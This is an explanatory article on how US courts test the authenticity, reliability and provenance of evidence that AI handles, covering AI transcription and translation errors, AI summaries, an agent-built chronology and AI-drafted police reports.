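# Integrity and provenance of evidence handled by AI in legal proceedings

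## What must evidence show before a court relies on it, and where does AI touch it?

Courts settle disputed facts using evidence such as testimony, documents, recordings, physical objects and, increasingly, data from phones and computers. AI systems now handle much of that material before a judge or jury sees it. They transcribe interviews, summarise files, draft police reports and pick out the documents that one side must give the other. AI can also fabricate a recording of something that never happened. A lawyer who faces such material needs to know its provenance (where it came from and what people or machines did to it) and whether the handling changed what it shows.

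Courts have so far handled AI-related evidence mostly under rules older than the technology. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, a body of senior judges, released updated guidance on AI and digital evidence, as Mach reported in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (2026). The lawyer Kyla Lee notes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the guidance creates no new law and refers judges to familiar tools, such as authentication, weight and cross-examination. United States federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, which have been in force since 1975 and are a model for the states. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) reprints them as amended to December 2024.

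### The questions a court asks

Suppose a crane brake fails on a Thursday and injures a worker. The worker's lawyers interview the crane company's former site manager for 40 minutes and record him on a phone. He tells them that the brake had failed an inspection in March. They ask when he told his director, Dana, about the fault, and at minute 31 he answers, "I don't think I told Dana before Thursday." The lawyers want to use the interview in court, which makes them its proponent and the company the opponent.

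The recording must be relevant, which under Rule 401 means only that it has some tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Evidence of a failed inspection easily meets that standard. Rule 403 still lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

Evidence must also be authentic, meaning it is what its proponent claims. Under Rule 901, the proponent needs only enough evidence that a jury could reasonably reach that conclusion. For a recording of the interview, one of the lawyers' staff who sat in the room can testify that this is the interview, or someone who knows the manager's voice can identify it. For some digital material, Rule 902 allows a written certificate in place of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, such as a phone's call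 log, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. In both cases, a qualified person must sign the certificate, and the proponent must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect.

Evidence must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. The usual objection is that nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. If the worker's lawyers play the recording to prove that the brake failed its inspection, the manager's words are hearsay, admissible only under one of the rules' more than two dozen exceptions or by some other way around the ban. An employee's statement about his job can be used against his employer, but only if he made it while he still worked there. The manager had already left, so the lawyers can't use that route.

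If the manager testifies and contradicts the recording, the lawyers can use it to attack his credibility. Under the 2024 text, it could also be used as evidence of the facts in it only if he had spoken under oath at a hearing or deposition. An amendment dropping that oath condition reached Congress in April 2026. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress acted, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence.

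The hearsay rule suits machine output poorly because Rule 801 defines a statement as something that a person asserts, so a program's output is not hearsay in its own right. The committee takes much the same view of AI, reasoning that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If a paralegal summarises the interview, the company can object to two layers of out-of-court statement, the manager's and the paralegal's, and Rule 805 requires an exception for each. If a program writes the summary, the company seems to lose the second objection, even though the summary could still contain mistakes.

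Rule 1002, which matters a good deal for AI, normally requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the recording. An accurate copy will usually do, and Rule 1004 excuses a party who lost the original without bad faith or cannot obtain it. Rule 1006 permits a summary of material too bulky to examine conveniently in court if the other side can inspect the underlying material, but a single 40-minute interview is probably not bulky enough. A dispute about what the manager said at minute 31 should therefore be settled by playing that part of the recording.

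Once the judge admits an item, the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) decides how much weight to give it. Even if the company loses every argument about admissibility, it can still tell the jury that the manager was guessing or that he left on bad terms.

These tests apply at trial. Under Rule 1101, the evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not apply to search warrants, bail, sentencing or grand juries, and many cases end in a plea or settlement before anyone argues about admissibility. An AI-drafted police report may have most of its effect at those stages, where it does not have to pass any of these tests.

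### Reliability, and why courts confuse it with authenticity

Evidence can be authentic, meaning it is what its proponent claims, and still be wrong, as with a printout from a badly calibrated breath-test machine. Whether the process behind the evidence gives correct results is a separate question of reliability, which the federal rules address chiefly through Rule 702 on expert witnesses. Under that rule, the proponent must show that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts, that the methods are reliable and that the expert applied them reliably to the case.

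Two court decisions shape how American judges assess expert evidence. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector, a federal appeals court held that expert evidence must rest on a technique that has gained general acceptance in its field. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use a version of that test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced it for the federal courts and told judges to examine the method themselves. They consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

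A new AI tool with excellent validation studies could pass *Daubert* but fail *Frye*, because no field has had time to accept it. Both tests apply to expert testimony, and a technician who only ran the tool and printed its answer may not count as an expert. The committee's draft Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 requirements to AI output presented this way.

The line between authenticity and reliability is clear enough on paper, but the rules themselves blur it. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", which is a reliability requirement inside an authentication rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines nineteen federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 that discuss the provision. In only two had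 the proponent actually relied on it. But the confusion is real:

- A Louisiana federal court, faced with Google Earth screenshots of a roof, relied on an earlier appeals court discussion under which the proponent would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy. Showing that the images came from Google Earth would not have been enough.
- A New York federal court refused to admit, as a category, spreadsheets of encrypted messages. The government's certificate of authenticity, it found, did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.
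- A Mississippi federal court held that movement data from a UPS truck did not authenticate itself, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system.
- A federal appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag was accurate, in answer to an argument about authentication.

Nineteen opinions is a small sample, and it covers only written rulings. All four courts were also applying the text of the rule. In these cases, confusing authenticity with reliability made authentication harder than it should be. With AI, the worry is the opposite, that a court might trust an output because a certificate confirms it came from a given system. The committee's note to draft Rule 707 states that a Rule 902(13) certificate covers authenticity and does not assure reliability.

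### Two standards of proof

Under Rule 104(a), the judge makes most preliminary decisions on admissibility. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the judge must find the facts those decisions depend on by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. Berman, in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (2026), quotes the examples the rule's drafters gave in 1972. A spoken warning shows that a person had notice only if that person heard it, and a letter is someone's admission only if that person wrote or authorised it. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that under this rule the judge need only decide whether a jury could reasonably find that other fact. The same standard applies to authentication.

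The gap between the two standards matters most when the judge has doubts. Suppose she hears both sides and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the crane recording is genuine. If she had to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, she would exclude it. On the lower standard, she has to consider whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. If a credible witness swears that he held the phone during the interview, a jury could well believe him, so the jury hears the recording.

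In August 2026 the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policy body, proposed writing the higher standard into Rule 104(a). Its *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would require the proponent to establish preliminary facts by a preponderance unless the rules provide otherwise. The proposal responds to many courts' practice of treating the requirements for expert evidence as questions of weight for the jury, which had already led to a similar amendment of Rule 702 in 2023. It would also drop "conditional relevance" from Rule 104(b) and apply the lower standard to all questions of relevance. The U.S. Courts notice sets a comment deadline of 15 February 2027, and on the usual timetable the change could not take effect before December 2028.

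The proposal leaves Rule 901 unchanged, which matters for AI. The committee's note lists it among the rules that keep a lower standard, for the usual reason that the jury can decide the point as well as the judge and is unlikely to be misled. That seems fair for a dispute over who wrote a letter, but it is much harder to accept for a convincing synthetic voice. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, told its May 2026 meeting that lay jurors are not equipped to detect deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated with AI. A working draft of Rule 901(c) would therefore raise the standard once the opponent produces evidence of fabrication. Neither AI draft is close to adoption, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

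### Chain of custody and hashes

A party can often support an item's authenticity with a chain of custody, the record of who held the item, when, and what they did with it. For a bag of drugs, the chain might run from the officer who sealed it to the evidence clerk and the laboratory analyst, each of whom signs and dates the label. American courts generally treat a gap in the chain as a reason to give the item less weight, and exclude it only if the gap leaves real doubt about what the item is.

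Digital files need a further safeguard, because anyone can copy or edit one without leaving a noticeable mark. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short value that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Even a small change to the file produces a string that looks unrelated, so the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An examiner who copies the manager's interview from the phone computes the hash of the original file and the hash of the copy. If they match, the two files are for all practical purposes identical. The examiner can certify the match in writing, which is the main use of Rule 902(14).

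Some older hashing methods are weaker. In 2017, researchers built two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, which is one reason examiners have moved to newer methods.

A matching hash proves only that the bytes have not changed since someone computed the first value. The manager may have been lying, someone may have cut out a sentence before hashing the file, or a voice-cloning program may have made the whole recording, and every later copy would still match. A mismatch is ambiguous too, because a messaging app that compresses the audio will change the hash even though every word survives.

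For AI, the most important limit of hashing is that it can't show whether a transcript matches the recording. The transcript is a new file with its own hash, and no calculation connects that hash to the recording's. Lawyers can prove that neither file has been altered even if the transcript is wrong.

### Three roles of AI

In its simplest role, AI processes existing evidence. It transcribes or translates an interview, cleans up the audio, or sorts ten thousand emails. The underlying item is genuine, and the risk is that everyone works from a processed version that differs from it.

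AI can also produce the evidence itself. A facial recognition system can identify a man in a video or, in the committee's example, a program can compare two works of art for similarity. The conclusion exists only as output, so there is no original to check it against. Such evidence is usually easy to authenticate, but its reliability is hard to establish.

Someone may also use AI to fabricate evidence and present it as real. The dispute is then entirely about authenticity, and the software's accuracy is irrelevant, because a recording made with a flawless voice clone is still fabricated.

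The federal committee has organised its work around acknowledged AI output and deepfakes, so AI's processing role gets less separate attention. Yet much everyday legal work falls on the border between processing and producing. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the example of Cellebrite, a widely used tool for extracting data from phones. She accepted that a plain extraction, which mirrors the phone, may need no expert. But she argued that if someone then feeds the data to an AI tool that finds patterns or infers relationships, the result is an opinion and needs different treatment. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, made the same distinction between copying a phone's contents and deciding which of the owner's contacts are key.

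The distinction between copying evidence and making choices about it is sensible, though not always easy to draw. Transcription software has to choose a word when a speaker mumbles, even though transcription looks like copying, while summarizing involves choices throughout.

### The same interview, in the hands of an agent

The worker's lawyers have the recording and a filing deadline. They give the case folder to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses for itself which files to open and which tools to use. They ask it for a chronology of the accident. The agent transcribes the 40-minute recording, summarises the transcript, and writes a chronology that cites the summary. The lawyers file the chronology with the court.

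A fixed program, such as one that computes hashes, follows the same instructions in the same order every time, so an expert can test it on known inputs and predict with some confidence how it will treat new ones. An AI agent's behavior is much harder to predict from tests. It may open six files on one run and nine on the next, because the underlying model usually chooses its words partly at random and each step depends on the results of the one before. The vendor may also have changed the model between runs. Most of the intermediate steps do not appear in the finished document, and unless someone kept a log, there may be no record of them.

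Small error rates also add up. If a task takes 20 steps and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82 per cent. Real steps are not independent, since an agent that misreads a name early may then search for documents about the wrong person.

The crane case gives things to go wrong at every stage:

- When the agent opens the folder, it may pick a compressed copy of the recording, or only the first part if the phone split the interview in two. It may also find a lawyer's draft notes and treat them as a source.
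- In the transcript it may drop a single short word, so that "I don't think I told Dana before Thursday" becomes "I think I told Dana before Thursday". It may give the interviewer's words to the manager, skip a passage where both speak at once, or insert words in a silence. Forty minutes of talk at 150 words a minute is 6,000 words, and an error rate of only 2 per cent would leave 120 of them wrong.
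- In the summary the hedge may go. "I think I told Dana" turns into "he told Dana". The manager may correct himself at minute 38, and the summary may leave the correction out. It may also report a suggestion that the interviewer put to him as something he volunteered.
- In the chronology "before Thursday" may harden into a date: "Wednesday: site manager informs director of brake fault." The entry now sits between an inspection report and an email, in the same typeface, and looks as solid as they do. Its citation leads to the summary and not to the recording, or perhaps to a page of the summary that does not exist.
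- Before filing, a lawyer may check the entry against the summary, find that the two agree, and sign. The check was honest, but it tested one link out of three.

Afterwards, the recording still has its original hash and an unbroken chain of custody, and the manager's former colleagues would all recognise his voice. The company's lawyers see one line in a chronology, according to which the manager warned his director the day before the accident. If they have the recording, they can find minute 31 and show that the line is wrong. But the chronology does not show whether the error arose in the transcript, the summary or a step nobody saw, or how many other entries came about the same way.

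## Can an AI transcript or translation stand in for the recording?

The crane lawyers can settle what the manager said by playing minute 31 of the recording. Most people who rely on an interview read only the transcript, because they can search and quote it, so an error stays in it until someone has a reason to check the recording. An AI transcript is usually good enough for finding a passage or following the general sense of a conversation. Relying on one is much riskier when a case depends on the exact words, partly because of how the software produces the text.

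### From sound to text

Older speech recognition systems had separate components for identifying speech sounds, matching them to spellings and predicting likely word sequences. Modern systems use a single model for all three tasks, trained on huge collections of audio paired with transcripts, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The best-studied example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and many products still use.

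Whisper takes up to 30 seconds of sound at a time and converts it into a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment. It then writes text piece by piece, computing what is probable for each piece given the sound and the words it has already written. The earlier words help with unclear speech. If a witness says that the brake failed, the sound fits "break" just as well, but the context favours the right spelling. Where the sound is faint or missing, the model relies mostly on the earlier words and can write a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) identifies this piece-by-piece method as one factor that makes the problem worse.

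A careful typist who can't make out a word writes "inaudible". Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages that they could not reliably make out. The software produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps.

### What an error rate leaves out

Developers usually report accuracy as a word error rate. A person prepares a reference transcript, and a program lines up the machine's version against it and counts the substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The rate is the total divided by the number of words spoken:

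word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a witness says "I did not sign the form" and the software drops "not". If that is the only error in a 1,000-word transcript, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, the same as if the software had dropped an "um". The vendor could truthfully advertise 99.9 per cent accuracy, even though the transcript shows the witness admitting to signing the form.

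The best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, had an error rate of about 4.4 per cent in November 2026. To find out what kinds of errors occur, Harrington and colleagues ran five-minute extracts from recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester through CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper built for word-for-word transcripts. Each man was recorded in a quiet room with his own microphone. Errors made up about 10 per cent of the text. Of the 1,341 errors, 59 per cent were substitutions, and 88.5 per cent of the substitutions changed the meaning.

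Many of the substitutions were nonsense ("Gurmukhi", a script, became "good monkey"), which at least alerts the reader. More troubling were the 26.5 per cent of substitutions that made sense and sounded like the recording but changed the speaker's meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". There were roughly 16 such errors per five-minute extract. The researchers' test for a change of meaning was strict enough to count "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that", and many of the 16 would make no difference to a case, but a reader without the audio cannot tell which ones would.

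### Accents, radios and body cameras

Error rates also vary with the speaker. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The word error rate averaged 35 per cent for the Black speakers and 19 per cent for the white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary. Those systems are long out of date, but Harrington found in 2023 that accent still affected accuracy, with recognisers doing worse on West Yorkshire English than on standard southern English.

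Police audio is harder still:

- On Baltimore police radio, the best off-the-shelf system in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (2026) had an error rate of about 48 per cent. Whisper tended to miss the numbers that make up police radio codes.
- On body-camera audio, *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 84 substitutions, 27 insertions and 46 deletions in 484 spoken words, a rate of 32 per cent. Running the sound through speech-enhancement software first made the transcript worse.

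The second sample contains about three minutes of talk. Both tests used versions of Whisper, so newer systems may well do better. Training on relevant audio also helps. In *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, Senthil and Fokoué (2026) adapted a small Whisper model to body-camera audio and cut its error rate by 39.7 per cent in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 50 per cent to about 30 per cent. Even so, an error rate measured on clear speech is a poor guide to how well a system will transcribe a roadside argument.

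The officer wears the camera, so the officer's voice is usually the clearest on the recording. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) notes that this can make the transcript of the civilian's words less accurate, and that people tend to talk over each other in the tense encounters that police managers most want to review. A court reading such a transcript may get a more accurate account of what the officer said than of what the civilian said.

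Identifying speakers is a separate task from transcribing words, and the standard word error rate doesn't measure it. If the interviewer asks "So Dana knew by Wednesday?" and the transcript attributes the line to the manager, the error rate can still be zero because every word is correct. In *AI vs. human transcription*, Reid and colleagues compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body-camera videos, about 23 hours of footage from a large American police department. The AI captured much of the wording but was noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were present. Most uses of a transcript in a criminal case depend on who said what. Reid and colleagues consider AI transcripts unsuitable for such uses but suitable for searching large collections.

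### Sentences nobody spoke

In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38 per cent were harmful, for example because they added violence or made up a connection between people.

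The problem is clearest when the audio is silence or noise. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) tested Whisper on sounds that contained no speech, so the correct transcript was blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3 per cent of the clips. The invented text often consisted of repeated acknowledgments or phrases typical of subtitles. In a police interview, an invented "okay" after an officer has read a suspect his rights could look like assent.

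Newer systems still have this fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), recognisers including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for about 25 per cent of a set of noise recordings. The paper's own model did so for only 4.5 per cent, and *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80 per cent in such errors without a loss of accuracy on speech, so the fault looks fixable. It is also rare when people talk continuously into a good microphone. In more than an hour of speech, Harrington and colleagues found one similar case, a fifteen-word utterance that appeared twice. But a lawyer who buys a transcription service seldom knows which model it uses or whether it includes such a fix.

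### How courts treat a transcript

American judges commonly tell jurors that the recording is the evidence and the transcript only helps them follow it. If jurors hear something different from what they read, they should go by what they hear. In *United States v. Onori* (1976), a federal appeals court said that parties who disagree about the wording should first try to settle on one transcript. If they can't, each side may give the jury its own, with evidence supporting it. This practice fits with the preference for the recording itself in Rule 1002, the best-evidence rule.

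AI transcripts fit into this arrangement quite well, provided somebody listens to the recording. In *U.S. v. Smith*, a Michigan case of June 2026, the defendant asked the court to exclude his statements to detectives. The detectives would have had to stop questioning him if he had clearly asked for a lawyer, and the government's own AI transcript quoted him as saying "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg played the audio and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" He ruled that Smith had not clearly asked for a lawyer, as eDiscovery Today reports in *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026).

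The software got one word in eight wrong. Nobody had verified the transcript, which the government supplied only to help readers follow the audio. The mistake happened to favour the defendant. If the software had turned a real request into a question, the defence would have needed to catch it, and a busy defence lawyer might not have replayed an interview that seemed to contain nothing useful.

The lawyer Proler notes that in *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024), a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider auto-generated transcripts because they contained errors.

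Depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, have more formal safeguards. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an officer certifies that the record is accurate. If the witness or a party asks in time, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript and list changes. State rules vary, and in December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court decided whether AI can transcribe depositions.

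Patrick Hughey sued a construction company over his dismissal and recorded a deposition through Skribe.ai. The service makes a video and uses speech-to-text software to produce a transcript, which a person who is not a certified court reporter helps prepare. The trial court struck the transcript and barred him from taking more depositions that way. The Texas Court of Appeals (2025) declined to intervene, partly because he still had two months before trial to hire a certified reporter.

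The Texas Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Blacklock wrote in *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026) that when a party records a deposition on video, Texas law neither requires nor forbids any particular method of transcribing it. An opponent can still ask for a certified reporter to redo the transcript, but must first show that the method or the transcript is unreliable. The court did not decide whether Skribe's method is accurate. Putting the burden on the objector seems fair when both sides have the video, because the objector can play it and list the mistakes, but it would be much less fair if the recording were gone.

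### When the transcript is the official record

Under federal law, the certified official transcript of a trial or hearing counts as correct unless someone shows otherwise, and appeal judges rely mainly on it. The parties can ask the trial court to correct the transcript, but a lawyer who takes over the case on appeal wasn't in the room and may not know it contains an error.

In *Williams v. State* (July 2026), an appeal against a 40-year sentence, the Indiana Court of Appeals had to work from a faulty transcript. The transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the judge and an objection to the bailiff, got names wrong, and contained typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony. In a footnote that Simple Justice quotes in *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), the court wrote that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript and that anyone who uses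 it must proofread the result. The court inferred AI's possible role from the kinds of error, and still felt able to decide the appeal. These misattributions were easy to spot because bailiffs don't make objections. If the transcript had swapped two witnesses who gave similar evidence, the judges might not have noticed.

One reason to use AI for transcription is speed. A human transcriber needs four to ten times the length of a recording, by an estimate that Harrington and colleagues cite, while software can finish hundreds of times faster than the speech. Cost is another reason. In England, a transcript of a Crown Court case can cost a victim hundreds or even thousands of pounds. In April 2026, the UK government announced, in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a study of whether its in-house tool, Justice Transcribe, could meet the required accuracy standards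 for less money. Some tribunal judges already use live AI transcription in pilots. The early results that the Justice AI Unit highlights concern workload and faster preparation of decisions. These are real benefits, but they don't show whether the transcripts are accurate.

The other argument is the shortage of court reporters. In California, about 71 per cent of some 4.2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings between April 2023 and March 2026 had no word-for-word record, according to California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*. The state's supreme court has said that lacking such a record will often be fatal to an appeal. For those litigants, an imperfect AI transcript would be much better than nothing. But state law does not authorise electronic recording in those kinds of hearing, so an AI would have no authorised recording to transcribe. Two legal nonprofits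 asked the supreme court to let low-income litigants have a recording when no reporter is available, according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*. A person or a machine could then transcribe the recording, and anyone could check the transcript against it.

Alabama's supreme court ordered a pilot of recording and transcription technology in June 2026. Its administrators said they did not intend to replace current reporters, but the state's court reporters campaigned against the pilot with "No AI in my courtroom" stickers, according to their profession's journal, The JCR (2026). A U.S. Senate bill from March 2026, the *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), would set up a task force on speech-to-text in the courts and the litigant's right to an accurate record.

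### When a human check is enough

Having a person check the transcript, the usual remedy for these errors, works less well than it sounds because reading a transcript changes what people hear, an effect psychologists call priming. In a pilot study by Harrington and Tompkinson, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even with good audio. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, who have extensive training in phonetics, missed errors in their first rounds of review and needed several drafts.

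A check is also useless if the reviewer never listens to the recording. Harrington and colleagues point out that when software also writes a summary, the reviewer may read only the summary. The same risk arises when software drafts police reports from body-camera audio.

AI should, however, be compared with the people who do this work now. Harrington told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that experts are very probably not involved in the vast majority of cases with relevant recorded speech. Several police forces said that the clerks who type up interviews now also transcribe body-camera, phone and doorbell recordings. Tired clerks make mistakes too, and AI followed by a proper check may well do better.

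A lawyer could properly check the transcript of the 40-minute crane interview by listening to the whole recording twice, once without the transcript and once with it, and stopping at every name, date, "not" and change of speaker. That is 80 minutes of playback, compared with about two and a half to seven hours to type up the interview from scratch. For the few lines that matter most, a colleague who hasn't seen the transcript could write down what she hears. If the two versions agree, the lawyer signs the transcript, and the company gets a copy of the audio, then the objection that a machine produced the first draft would be weak.

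This kind of check can't help when a recording is so poor that careful listeners disagree about what it contains. In that case, a transcript that presents uncertain words as certain, whether made by a person or a machine, may do more harm than a gap marked "inaudible".

### Translation is harder to check

If the manager had spoken Spanish, most jurors would not understand minute 31 of the recording. Courts therefore reverse their usual approach, and judges often instruct jurors to accept the English translation in evidence even if they know the language and would translate it differently. This ensures that all jurors decide on the same evidence. Because the translation stands in for the recording, the parties need to dispute its accuracy before the jury sees it.

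Machine translation makes some errors that transcription does not. The Spanish sentence "Dijo que lo firmó" can mean that he said he signed it, that she said she signed it, or that one of them said the other did. English requires a subject for each verb, so the software has to choose one, and the translation doesn't show that the original was ambiguous. A human translator can note the ambiguity. Software can also choose the wrong sense of a word. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car, and the program produced a question closer to "Can I find the car?" The federal judge found that the government had not proved real consent and excluded the drugs found in the search.

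When AI transcribes foreign speech and then translates the transcript, errors in the transcript carry over into the translation. A nonsensical word that would have alerted a reader of the transcript may be translated into ordinary English.

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 604 requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm that the translation will be true, and a federal statute sets up a certification programme for court interpreters. In American immigration courts, a foreign-language document needs an English translation and a signed certificate in which the translator vouches for the translation's accuracy and their own competence. In the European Union, Directive 2010/64 gives suspects a right to written translations of essential documents and requires those translations to be good enough to keep the proceedings fair. Software can't take an oath, and someone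 who doesn't know the source language can't honestly vouch for its output, so in practice a competent bilingual person has to compare the two texts and sign.

Orange County's court in California built its translation system around human review. It customised Microsoft's translation software, hired certified translators and interpreters to check the output, tracked the errors and put disclaimers on translated documents, according to *Navigating AI in court translation* from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports state judiciaries. A webinar the NCSC held with the Thomson Reuters Institute dealt mainly with written documents rather than spoken interpretation.

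Live interpretation leaves no time to correct a sentence before the witness answers the next question. There is also less to check the interpretation against afterwards, because the court reporter normally takes down only the English. If a court let a machine interpret, it would need to record the original speech as well, or nobody could later find out what the witness had said.

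## Can an AI summary or police report be trusted as an account of what happened?

A transcript is meant to contain every word, so anyone with the recording can check it line by line. A summary leaves most of the words out on purpose, which makes its errors harder to define and harder to find. Suppose the crane company's mechanic testifies: "I think the pads were worn, but I'd have to check the sheet. Pete told me he'd ordered new ones. I never saw them." An AI summary of that answer could go wrong in several ways:

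| Line in the summary | Problem |
|---|---|
| The brake pads were worn. | The mechanic's doubt has gone. |
| The mechanic ordered new pads. | Pete said that he had ordered them. |
| Pete said in February that he had ordered new pads. | Nobody mentioned a month. |
| The company knew that the crane was unsafe. | This is an inference, and the mechanic never said it. |
| Pete told the mechanic that he had ordered new pads. | True, but the mechanic never saw any. |

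A lawyer who checks each line against the testimony will catch the first four. The last line will pass that check because what it says is accurate, and only someone who reads the whole answer will notice what it leaves out.

### How often summaries go wrong

Some of the most careful error counts come from medicine. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 AI-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. They found that 1.47 per cent of the 12,999 sentences in the notes contained something the transcript did not support, or about two sentences for every five notes. They also found that 3.45 per cent of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts held information that the notes wrongly left out, or nearly four omissions per note. The doctors rated 44 per cent of the unsupported sentences as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment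 if left uncorrected, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. Better prompts cut the major errors considerably.

These models seem to drop qualifications often. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts and found them nearly five times as likely as human-written summaries to turn a limited finding into a general one. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made this worse. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date.

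AI can outperform lawyers on legal material. In 2025, Vals AI, a testing company, compared several legal AI tools with practising lawyers. On questions about legal transcripts, the best tool scored about 78 per cent and the lawyers about 54 per cent. The graders used checklists of points that a good answer should contain, which catch missing points better than invented ones. Still, lawyers also leave things out when they summarise a long deposition at the end of the day.

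The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* covers a pilot of software that drafts witness statements for British police. The AI statements were less readable than the average officer's, and the first version sometimes invented content.

### What a court asks of a summary

If the crane company had 4,000 maintenance sheets, Rule 1006, the rule on summaries of bulky material, would let the worker's lawyers offer a table of the brake inspections instead of reading the sheets aloud. The sheets must be admissible, and the table then counts as evidence itself. In *United States v. Bray* (1998), a federal appeals court added that such a summary must be accurate and unbiased, and that the person who supervised its preparation should normally testify. Lawyers who had an AI agent build the table would need a witness who had supervised the work. Someone who only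 typed the request and skimmed the result would do badly under cross-examination.

Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as a timeline that a lawyer shows the jury during argument. The judge may allow one unless dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. An illustrative aid is not evidence, and it stays out of the jury room unless all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. The statement "The company knew that the crane was unsafe" might be acceptable as argument on such a timeline, but it should not appear in a Rule 1006 summary, because the jury may treat that summary as proof.

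Rule 1006 requires access to the source because a summary can be trusted only as far as it matches the source. If the company had only the summary of the mechanic's testimony, it could not discover that he never saw the new pads.

Neither rule governs charging or bail decisions, where police reports have much of their effect. At a criminal trial, the prosecution usually can't put an officer's report in evidence, because the hearsay exception for public records doesn't cover what police officers observed. The officer testifies instead. By then, the prosecutor, the bail judge and the defence lawyer may all have relied mainly on the report.

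### From body camera to police report

The best-known tool for drafting these reports is Draft One, which Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched in April 2024. Adams, Barter and colleagues described how it works when they tested it that year, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group, examined it in July 2025. A report takes shape as follows:

1. The officer's body camera records the encounter. Draft One uses only the sound, so agencies encourage officers to describe aloud what they see, as the US Justice Department's COPS Office explains.
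2. Software turns the sound into a transcript, with the usual risk of errors when the audio is noisy.
3. The officer selects the type of incident, its seriousness and whether there was an arrest.
4. A version of ChatGPT writes a narrative from the transcript and those selections.
5. The draft includes blanks in square brackets, where the officer can add what the microphone missed. The officer can also simply delete them.
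6. The officer corrects the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the text into the report.
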